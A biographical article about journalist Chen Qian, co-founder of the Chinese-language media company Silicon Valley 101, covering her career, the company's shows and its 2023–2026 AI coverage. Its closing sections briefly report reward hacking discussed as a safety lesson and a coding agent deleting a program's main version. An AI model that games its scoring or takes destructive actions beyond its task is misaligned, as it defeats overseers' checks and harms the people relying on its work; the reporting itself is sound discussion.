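# Chen Qian (陈茜), journalist and co-founder of Silicon Valley 101

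## Education and career in television and financial news

Chen Qian (陈茜) is a Chinese-language technology and business journalist. She worked for CNBC, the American business news network, and later co-founded Silicon Valley 101 (硅谷101), a Silicon Valley media company that makes a podcast and a video show. In her English-language profiles, her name appears with the given name first, as Qian Chen, and the company's name appears as Valley101.

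Chen Qian shares the English spelling of her name with a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The spelling is common, partly because several Chinese characters are written "Qian" in English. The *BibTeX records* for "Qian Chen" in dblp, a computer science bibliography, list research papers in engineering and computer vision that have no visible connection with her. Her name in Chinese characters is a more reliable way to identify her. The 硅谷101 site tags a podcast episode of 22 November 2023 with 陈茜.

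Almost everything on record about Chen's life before Silicon Valley 101 comes from two short, undated, unsigned biographies. One is The Org's *Qian Chen*, from a website of company organisation charts and career profiles. The other is CES's *Qian Chen*, a speaker page from the annual technology trade show in Las Vegas, where she appeared on a panel about investing in AI. Chen or her company probably supplied most of the facts, since speakers usually send conferences their own biographies and career sites draw heavily on what people post about themselves.

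The two pages also share some wording. On both, her company's purpose is to "capture" stories about technology, and its shows are "award-winning". The pages may well derive from the same text, in which case their agreement on a fact is little better evidence than either page alone.

### Education

The Org lists Chen as having a bachelor's degree from Syracuse University and a master's degree in data journalism from Stanford University. It also mentions "additional studies" at City University of Hong Kong and New York University. It lists no degree from either, and the phrase could mean anything from a short course to an exchange term. It gives no dates for these studies and no subject for the bachelor's degree.

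In data journalism, reporters collect and analyse data to find or test a story. *Irena Fisher-Hwang, EE PhD ’19 finds her passion in data-driven reporting* (2019), from Stanford's electrical engineering department, describes how Fischer-Hwang, an engineer turning to journalism, had helped develop "story recipes" that newsrooms could use to gather and analyse data for their own investigations.

CES also says Chen graduated from Stanford with an "M.S. in Data Journalism", which is probably not the degree's formal name. When Fischer-Hwang joined Stanford's journalism programme, the university described her course as a master's in communication, taught in the Communication Department (*Stanford grad trades STEM for storytelling*, 2019). If Chen took the same programme, "data journalism" describes her focus. People often shorten a degree's name this way, so the difference is no reason to doubt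 that she studied there, but the two biographies are still the only evidence that she did.

### Phoenix TV, Wall Street Multimedia and CNBC

Chen's earlier employers are listed only on The Org, which says she held "various reporting positions" at Wall Street Multimedia, Phoenix TV (a Chinese-language broadcaster based in Hong Kong) and other media organisations it does not name. It gives no details about Wall Street Multimedia.

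The order of these jobs is partly guesswork. The Org lists CNBC first, followed by CNBC Asia, Wall Street Multimedia and Phoenix TV. Career summaries usually run from latest to earliest, which would make Phoenix TV the first of the four jobs. But the only date on the page is 2019, for her work as a financial reporter and moderator for CNBC. The Org lists the CNBC Asia job under "prior experience", which could mean before 2019 or only before Silicon Valley 101.

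CNBC Asia is the Asian service of CNBC, a pay-television business news channel that NBCUniversal's news group owned in 2021, according to China Daily's *4th CNBC East Tech West Event amplifies new ideas, voices in Nansha* (2021). The Org describes Chen's role there as bilingual, without naming the languages (probably Mandarin and English), and says she hosted a financial segment "reaching over 100 million viewers".

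The 100 million figure is best read as a potential audience, and it describes the outlets that carried the segment more than Chen's own following. A broadcaster's reach often means the number of people who can receive a channel, including those who never watch it. An audience figure would come with a programme title, a period and a method of measurement, and The Org provides none of these.

In her 2019 role, Chen contributed articles to CNBC and hosted sessions of East Tech West "in Davos and Asia", according to The Org. East Tech West was CNBC's invitation-only technology conference in Nansha, a district of Guangzhou in southern China. At the first edition, Chinese and Western technology companies and venture capitalists discussed where growth might come from next, according to *East Tech West 2018 key trends* by the marketing agency VML. Speakers argued that a few giants already dominated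 e-commerce and ride-hailing in China, but that health, finance and manufacturing still had room for newcomers.

The second edition, held from 18 to 20 November 2019, had more than 35 panels and "fireside chats" (informal on-stage interviews). Nasdaq, Huawei, Ant Financial and JD sent representatives, according to China Daily's *Global tech talents gather in Nansha* (2019). If Chen began moderating in 2019, this is the earliest edition she could have moderated at, but The Org does not specify which editions she attended.

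A moderator at such an event questions executives and investors in front of an audience and keeps the discussion moving. The job requires knowledge of the subject but differs from reporting, because the organiser chooses the guests and usually the theme. CNBC staged the 2021 edition together with the Nansha government, according to a China Daily article that was itself an advertorial, meaning paid promotion in the form of news.

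The reference to Davos is harder to explain. The Swiss town hosts the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum, a gathering of political and business leaders that CNBC covers. The forum's biography of CNBC correspondent Arjun Kharpal mentions his reporting from Davos separately from his reporting at East Tech West in Nansha. CNBC may have held an East Tech West session in Switzerland, but it seems at least as likely that whoever wrote Chen's profile combined two separate moderating jobs.

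### Her CNBC work and when it ended

Neither biography gives the title, subject or date of any story Chen did for CNBC. No CNBC article or broadcast of hers was available to check, so her methods there and the companies or markets she covered remain unknown. She may still have published a good deal, but television segments are hard to trace by a reporter's name, and a bilingual presenter's work may have aired under a Chinese title.

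Chen Qian could also be credited with the work of Qin Chen, a different journalist whose name differs by one letter. Qin Chen was a documentary producer at CNBC before she reported from Beijing for Inkstone, a news site of the *South China Morning Post*, according to her ChinaFile biography. Both women have covered Chinese technology, so a byline and a matching subject would not be enough to show who made a piece. Other evidence, such as a photograph of her or a mention of Stanford or Silicon Valley 101, would be needed to link it to Chen Qian.

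The biographies differ on whether she still works for CNBC. The Org has her there "since 2019", in the present tense, and puts "Financial Reporter/moderator" at the top of the page, although the text below opens with her position at Valley101. CES calls her "a former TV reporter of CNBC". Perhaps she left and nobody updated The Org's page. Both descriptions could also be accurate, since she may have given up a television job but continued to write and moderate for CNBC occasionally. Neither explanation can be confirmed, because both pages are undated and there is no dated source for her departure.

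If The Org has the right start year for Chen's job at CNBC, she was already working there when the Silicon Valley 101 podcast began. The podcast, which she did not start, released its first episode on 10 February 2020, according to 硅谷101's *Episode Archive*.

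## Silicon Valley 101 from podcast to media company

The journalist Hong Jun (泓君) started Silicon Valley 101 as a podcast in February 2020. The podcast's own description, as listed in the independent directory Pod Engine under *硅谷101*, credits Hong Jun alone with initiating it and describes the show as a series of in-depth interviews on new technology, knowledge and ideas. The description is good evidence of who began the podcast, since its makers had little reason to leave out a founder, but weaker evidence of who joined later, because podcasters often leave descriptions unchanged for years.

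The early podcast was largely about business. Episodes from spring 2020 in the 硅谷101 archive cover American oil futures falling below zero, short sellers' attacks on Chinese companies listed in the United States, and the troubles of American universities during the pandemic. Several episodes compared China and the United States directly, including one on why Uber was laying off staff when its Chinese counterpart Didi was not, and another on why live-streaming had not caught on in America.

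### Chen's arrival and the founding of the company

No available source gives a date for Chen's arrival, the first video or the founding of Valley101 as a company. The earliest dated link between her and Silicon Valley 101 is the podcast episode tagged with her name in November 2023. The tag could mark a guest or a host, so it does not prove that she worked there by then.

Both of Chen's profiles list her as a co-founder of Valley101, but neither credits her with starting the podcast. The company and the podcast are easy to confuse because they share a name. Most likely, Hong Jun's podcast came first and later became one of two main shows at a company Chen helped set up.

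Hong Jun is almost certainly another co-founder, since the podcast is half of what the company makes. But neither profile names Chen's co-founders or gives their number. The Org doesn't place Chen on an organisation chart, so her page there lists no colleagues either.

The Org lists the company as "Valley101.Inc", which suggests a corporation registered in the United States. A state company register would normally show when it was incorporated, but the video show could have started before then.

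### Chen's role and the other hosts

The Org lists Chen as co-founder and chief operating officer, while CES lists her only as co-founder. The pages are undated, so it is unclear whether she became chief operating officer later, gave up the role, or held it all along and left it out of her conference biography.

Chen is Silicon Valley 101's chief operating officer and also presents programmes. The latest dated evidence of her role is *对话叶奇意* ("A conversation with Ye Qiyi"), published on 29 July 2026 by the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体 (TMTPost). It is the written version of Chen's interview with an investor in the Chinese AI company Moonshot.

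Chen welcomes the guest to Silicon Valley 101 and later mentions a play on the guest's nickname that she thought of while writing the interview outline, which shows that she did at least some of the preparation herself. The article gives her no title, so it is unclear whether she was still chief operating officer in the second half of 2026.

It is less clear how the founders divide the two shows. Hong Jun, who also uses the name Jane, was still interviewing guests for the podcast in April 2025. Neither profile identifies Chen as the lead of the video show, though her years in television would make her the obvious choice. The July 2026 article doesn't specify whether her interview first ran as a video or as a podcast.

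Liu Yiming (刘一鸣), who is not known to be a founder, has also hosted the podcast. According to the podcast directory Pod Engine, Liu presented two episodes in April 2025, one about Rocket Lab, a launch company that competes with SpaceX, and one about tariffs. The directory names He Bi as a second host of the tariffs episode but also lists "Dr. He Bi" among the guests, so He Bi was probably a guest whom it listed as a host by mistake.

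### Formats and platforms

The podcast mostly publishes long interviews, usually with one or two specialists on a single subject. One exception, released in March 2025, was a 33-minute episode of 15 audio stories about moments when AI had moved or startled people, which 硅谷101 tags as submissions. The Org also lists explainer videos and documentaries among the company's output, but doesn't name any. Explainers, which often use a narrator and graphics to show how a technology or business works, take much more scripting and editing than recorded conversations.

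The company publishes its videos on YouTube and on Bilibili, a Chinese video-sharing site. It needs both to reach Chinese speakers everywhere, because mainland China blocks YouTube. Bilibili averaged 103 million daily users, many of them young, according to *Math, Space, and Home Renovations*, a Sixth Tone article about the site's top channels of 2023.

Silicon Valley 101 also publishes written versions. The podcast's description directs listeners to a "public account" named 硅谷101, a term that usually means a publisher's channel on WeChat, China's main messaging app, which users follow much like a newsletter. Silicon Valley 101 also publishes articles on TMTPost and on NetEase, a Chinese internet company with a large news portal.

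The text of the July 2026 interview, for example, runs to 21,458 characters by the site's count and is laid out as questions and answers after a short introduction to the subject. Chen and her guest mix English words into their Chinese, as people in the technology business often do. The text includes bracketed translations of terms such as "infra" and "noise" for readers in China who may not know the jargon.

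TMTPost (钛媒体) credits the piece to Silicon Valley 101 (硅谷101) and labels it a contribution, so it is the company's own work rather than an independent report about Chen. The page also gives Shanghai as the piece's origin. Silicon Valley 101 may have someone in China who handles its publishing there, but the location could equally be that of a TMTPost editor.

The company's TMTPost account is probably at least five years older than this article. The file name of its profile picture contains a number that converts to 28 June 2021 when read as a standard computer timestamp. Similar numbers in the file names of the article's images convert correctly to the afternoon it was published. If the 2021 date is right, Silicon Valley 101 had begun to spread beyond podcast apps within about 17 months of its first episode. The date does not show whether Chen had joined by then.

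### Output and audience

The podcast's archive is the best measure of the company's growth because it lists dated episodes. It had 213 episodes up to 17 September 2025, according to 硅谷101, and 224 up to 14 December, according to a later copy from 硅谷101, a rate of one new episode every eight days. A still later copy has 247. Its newest episode has no visible date, but at the same pace the podcast would have reached that number around June 2026.

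Two runs of consecutive episodes from the archive, one early and one recent, show what changed:

| | April to July 2020 | May to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 15 | 27 |
| Average gap between episodes | 7.6 days | 7.8 days |
| Average length | 42 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Episodes longer than an hour | 0 | 21 |
| Episodes largely or partly about AI | 2 | 13 |

The podcast came out no more often in 2025 than in its first months. In the years between, episodes were more than ten days apart on average. By 2025, episodes were about two-thirds longer, and AI had grown from an occasional subject to the subject of about half of them. (This count is based on titles, tags and one-line summaries, and a few episodes could be classified either way.) The other half remained as varied as before, covering subjects such as American drug prices, hair loss, trading cards and Japanese conveyor-belt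 sushi.

These figures cover only the podcast, and they measure its output rather than its audience. The only overall audience figure is a claim on the undated CES page that the company's two shows have "over 3 million subscribers across the globe."

Three million is a plausible total across many platforms, but it almost certainly overstates the number of separate people. Someone who follows the podcast on a phone and the video show on YouTube would count twice. The overlap between YouTube and Bilibili is probably smaller, since most people in mainland China use only Bilibili. Subscribing to a channel is also usually free, and many people never return to channels they once followed.

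CES gives neither a date for the figure nor a breakdown by platform, so the figure cannot show how fast the audience grew, or how much of it came from the video show rather than from Hong Jun's podcast. Those details would also make the claim easy to test, because YouTube and Bilibili normally display a channel's follower count.

The podcast ranked seventh in an undated Apple Podcasts *Technology* chart, behind well-known English-language programmes such as *Lex Fridman Podcast* and *Darknet Diaries*. Apple compiles a separate chart for each country, and this one appears to cover a small market, where a modest number of listeners can put a show in the top ten.

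### Awards and income

Neither profile names an award, a year or an awarding organisation to support the phrase "award-winning". The phrase could refer to a journalism prize, an honour from a platform or something much smaller. According to Sixth Tone, Bilibili names 100 top creators every year, and since 2021 it has chosen them for professionalism and innovation instead of audience size. No available source connects Silicon Valley 101 with that list, and its awards remain unverified.

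The available sources also don't describe how Silicon Valley 101 earns money or name any investors in it. Podcasts and video channels commonly earn money from advertising, sponsorship and a share of platform revenue. The archive's one-line summaries mention no sponsors, but this is weak evidence that there were none, since podcasts more often disclose sponsors in the full episode notes or in the recording.

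## Reporting on OpenAI, AGI and AI safety, 2023 to 2026

Three terms recur in Chen's reporting on artificial intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of control. Alignment, part of that effort, means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend.

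In the available sources, Chen takes no position on AI risk or regulation, and nearly everything she says about them is a question to someone else. None of these sources credits her with a video about Anthropic or AI regulation, though she may have presented some, since video listings often omit the presenter's name.

### Episode 131 and the OpenAI crisis

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff revolted and Microsoft intervened. By 21 November Altman was returning and the board was changing, according to the timeline in TMTPost's *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details*. On 22 November Silicon Valley 101 released episode 131 of its podcast, an hour-long discussion of the crisis.

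硅谷101 tags the episode with the names of Chen, Zhou Hengxing (周恒星) and Tao Fangbo (陶芳波) but does not give their roles. Chen was probably a guest. Several episode titles from the following months name the person interviewed, and 硅谷101 tags each of those episodes with that person's name. No episode from that period is tagged with Hong Jun's name. If the tags follow the same pattern here, Hong Jun or another colleague hosted, and Chen, Zhou and Tao were the guests. But Chen could also have co-hosted, which would be natural for a co-founder.

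No transcript or notes of the conversation are available, so Chen's remarks are unknown. The only evidence of the episode's argument is its title and one-sentence summary, and it is not known who wrote them.

The title describes a contest between "two Silicon Valley forces", which the summary does not identify. They were most likely the people who wanted to turn OpenAI's technology into products quickly and those who wanted to move more slowly for safety, a common reading at the time. In the blog post *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, Willison took reporting by the journalists Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel as strong support for that reading.

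The title also calls Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, the "swordholder" (执剑人). The word comes from Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* novels, in which Earth deters a stronger alien civilisation by threatening to broadcast the location of the aliens' home world. Other civilisations would then destroy that world, and probably Earth too. The swordholder alone controls the broadcast. The threat works only while the aliens believe the swordholder would carry it out, and they attack as soon as the job passes to someone they think would not.

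Sutskever fits the role in one respect, because the three outside directors on OpenAI's six-member board needed his vote for a majority. The other two members were Altman and his ally Greg Brockman. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and said publicly within days that he regretted it.

The comparison could also have been about AI itself, with Sutskever protecting humanity from a dangerous machine. Reporters had already linked his part in the dismissal to fears about dangerous AI. In *Who is Ilya Sutskever*, published on 18 November, Mollman (2023) put him at the centre of the upheaval and asked why he worried so much about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "going rogue".

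### What Sutskever later said under oath

About two years later, Sutskever testified for nearly ten hours in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another OpenAI founder, had brought against the company. He accused Altman of a pattern of lying. According to TMTPost's summary of the allegations, Altman had set executives against one another and withheld important information, and the board could no longer oversee him properly. The article concluded that a failure of governance, not disagreement over alignment, had caused the crisis.

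On this account, the "two forces" framing leaves out the main complaint. The board had at least hinted at it before the episode was made, by giving a lack of candour as its reason for dismissing Altman. The speakers may have discussed it at length, but the title and summary don't mention it.

However, TMTPost's conclusion goes further than the evidence it reports. Directors who think a technology could be dangerous have more reason than most to insist on an honest chief executive, so the board could easily have both distrusted Altman and worried about safety. The board also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and putting Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei in charge. Former OpenAI researchers had founded Anthropic after disagreements over philosophy and governance, so it would be a surprising partner for a board that cared only about Altman's truthfulness.

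Sutskever is not a neutral witness either. He helped remove Altman, and the judge let Musk's lawyers ask whether Sutskever had a financial stake in OpenAI. His testimony is good evidence of the reasons he gives for his vote but weaker evidence of what Altman did.

Later evidence better supports other parts of the episode. Its summary says that Sutskever was widely thought to have played the decisive role and that the conflicts inside OpenAI were long-standing. In its account of the deposition, the AI podcast Limitless describes a year of "plotting" by Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer.

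That year of planning makes "swordholder" a poor comparison for Sutskever's place on the board. A deterrent works only if the other side knows about it, and Altman apparently didn't know about this plan, since the dismissal came as a shock. The comparison would be closer if Sutskever had openly warned Altman that he would vote him out unless Altman changed.

Silicon Valley 101 soon returned to OpenAI with an episode on 17 December 2023 that covered the company's governance and suggested Wikipedia as a model for choosing directors more openly, according to 硅谷101. Another episode, on 4 June 2024, covered the break-up of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which had worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, and OpenAI's removal of a ban on military uses of its technology, according to 硅谷101. Neither entry has Chen's name among its tags, so the criticism in these episodes does not show what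 she thinks.

### The 2026 interview with Tian Yuandong

Chen's own words are much easier to find in her interview with Tian Yuandong (田渊栋), a former research director at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory. Silicon Valley 101 posted the text on the NetEase portal (网易) on 6 June 2026. In 网易's *46.5亿估值的RSI新旅途、AI自进化、职场“蒸馏”与当代生存法则* (2026), Chen's name appears before the questions, which confirms that she conducted the interview. The interview was the second video podcast in a series on neolabs, young AI research companies that researchers from large laboratories often start. The text is adapted from the video, so some wording may differ from what the two said on camera.

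In this conversation, Chen reminds Tian that six months earlier, just after leaving Meta, he told her that many companies were approaching him. He now says he had more or less chosen his next employer by then but could not tell her.

That employer was Recursive Superintelligence, which Tian and seven others founded in early 2026. The company had no product but had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. When Chen asked why investors would put money into it, Tian said the best investors judge people, because in AI a plan can be out of date within two months. She also asked how eight founders divide the work and what happens when they disagree. He described the group as fairly democratic and said it had worked smoothly so far.

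The company shortens its name to RSI, which is also the usual abbreviation for its goal, recursive self-improvement. In this process, an AI system finds and fixes a weakness in how developers build or train AI. The resulting system is better and can find problems that the first one missed, so repeating the cycle could make progress faster and faster.

Tian described two stages. AI first takes over the tedious parts of research, which people can do for only so many hours a day, and later comes up with new ideas of its own. He hopes eventually to have a system that turns computing power into new knowledge. Such a system was still a long way off. A summary of the interview in *田渊栋加盟RSI实验室* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), puts the technology at one or two on a scale of ten.

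Recursive self-improvement is an old idea, but it became more practical once AI could write code and run experiments by itself. 虎嗅网's *RSI递归自进化* (2026), an explainer by the writer Xu Liang, gives the example of Anthropic's AI agents, which spent a total of 800 hours on the open research problem of how a weaker model can train a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap defined in the problem, while human researchers closed 23% in a week.

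Xu also gives the sceptics' case that improvement may follow an S-shaped curve, fast at first and then flat until somebody discovers a new principle. In that case, more computing power would not be enough to get past the flat part, and the first company to complete the cycle might not keep its lead.

#### Chen's questions about risk

Chen introduced the topic by contrasting Tian's company with the large laboratories. She said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still mostly rely on people to design models, collect data and do the labelling and alignment work. This is one of the few factual claims about AI that she makes in her own voice, and it exaggerates the difference. According to 虎嗅网, Anthropic's AI, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code in Anthropic's codebase, and OpenAI had set itself a deadline of March 2028 for a fully automated AI researcher.

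Chen then asked whether a self-improving system would gain real ability or only learn to score well on a particular measure. Tian said he hoped for real ability and called benchmarks, the standard tests for AI, a means to an end.

Next she asked whether people could still judge reliably once AI designs the experiments and assesses the results, a problem she called "evaluating the evaluator". Tian replied that people can judge for now because AI is not yet good enough to replace them. He expected many standards to become a matter of opinion later, as they already are when programmers disagree about how to organise code. People would then look at whether the final result was useful and satisfying.

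This answer leaves out the hardest case, in which a result is useful but contains a flaw nobody can spot. Such flaws become more likely as AI overtakes the people checking it. Chen did not point this out and moved on to interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it works.

Tian had told Chen earlier that interpretability was essential whether or not the industry's strategy of building ever larger models succeeded. If it succeeded, he said, people would need to make sure that a superintelligence did no harm, and if it failed, they would need to know why. Chen made good use of this when she asked whether interpretability would become more difficult once AI could change its own code or its weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour.

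Tian answered that it was more important than ever. He said it would help people foresee threats and might save computing power by showing early in training whether a model was turning out well. He did not say whether it would become more difficult, and Chen did not return to the point in the next question.

Tian's company wants AI to run for long periods and produce ideas that people would not have expected. In the most direct safety question of the interview, Chen asked where the line is between exceeding human expectations and losing control, and what mechanism would keep the system from crossing it.

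Tian again named interpretability. He said that if people can see what a model has found and inspect its inner workings, they can tell whether it has crossed the line or discovered something new. But people would then have to understand the inner workings of a system that keeps changing itself, which was the difficulty Chen had just raised.

Chen pressed Tian on risk several times and asked for a specific mechanism, which is more than many interviewers ask of a company founder. She was less persistent when his answer didn't address the question, and she didn't quote any outside critics to him. Tian also had a large financial interest in persuading people that self-improving AI can be safe.

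#### How the company presented the interview

Silicon Valley 101 published two different introductions to the interview. In the version published on 网易 on 6 June, it wrote that Anthropic had asked leading laboratories to prepare a coordinated slowdown that outsiders could verify, for when AI begins to speed up its own development. In the version from its WeChat account, which 虎嗅网 carried a day later, it wrote that Anthropic had called for a worldwide pause in AI development.

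The first version is almost certainly more accurate, since Xu's article also describes Anthropic's proposal as a coordinated slowdown. Preparing a way to slow down is a much smaller demand than stopping now. Neither introduction is signed, so the mistake may not be Chen's.

Safety was also a selling point. The caption of a short clip, 新浪财经's *RSI实验室田渊栋解析AI递归自我改进，安全与可解释性成焦点* (2026), opens with the question of whether the self-improvement route is safe. The rest summarises Tian's case for interpretability and includes no other view.

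Four months later, there was still little evidence to test his optimism. Investors had put more than $3 billion into self-improving AI in half a year, according to 虎嗅网's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), but no company had made the full cycle work. Recursive Superintelligence had produced no results that outsiders could verify.

### The Alignment 2026 conference

Silicon Valley 101 also runs a yearly technology conference called Alignment. The third took place on 10 and 11 October 2026 at the Plug and Play Tech Center in Sunnyvale, California. Silicon Valley 101 reported that more than a thousand people came, in its review of the event, *Alignment 2026大会全回顾* (网易, 2026).

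No available source describes Chen's role at the conference. As a co-founder, she probably helped plan it, and her experience as a moderator would have made her an obvious choice to appear on stage. However, Kolento Hou, co-founder and chief executive of Emergences Labs, moderated the opening panel.

That panel, on whether people can develop superintelligence safely, did cover alignment in the technical sense. Hou asked the audience who used AI every day, and nearly everyone raised a hand, but far fewer did when he asked who checked every step of its work.

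Long Phan, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, discussed a security incident that July involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He considered it a warning about reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in its rules or surroundings to earn a higher score. This is a basic alignment problem because the model optimizes for the score rather than what its makers wanted. Phan concluded that a better benchmark result does not make a model safer.

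According to 网易, the other two panellists were more concerned with catching bad behaviour than with giving AI the right goals. John Yan, the founder of Gutenberg, wanted several independent layers of defence, including safety training, outside evaluation and sandboxes (closed environments for running AI). He expected thousands of AI agents working together to move too fast for people to stop, so detection and emergency response would have to become automatic.

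Bo Li, a professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and co-founder of Virtue AI, gave the example of a coding agent that deletes the main version of a program while tidying up old copies. She described research in which one agent supervises another. The panel agreed that nobody yet has a mature way to make an AI follow human intentions once it is more capable than people.

Despite its name, the Alignment 2026 conference was about AI in general, though it opened with a serious session on safety. The company's announcement of early ticket sales, *【早鸟票开售】硅谷101 Alignment 2026千人大会来啦！* (网易, 2026), lists alignment as one of eight topics, alongside robotics, AI for science, recursive self-improvement and AI for making media. The event also had an AI host, a robot that made coffee and a competition for AI-made videos.

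The same announcement has Silicon Valley 101's boldest words on AGI, the conference slogan "AGI is here, so what?" The slogan drew on the claims of OpenAI, which had just released GPT-6 Astra, called it the most intelligent and best aligned model in the world, and declared that the age of AGI had begun.

The slogan starts from OpenAI's declaration and includes no definition of AGI to test it against. It is unsigned advertising for tickets, so it is weak evidence of what anyone at the company believes and no evidence that Chen thinks AGI has arrived.
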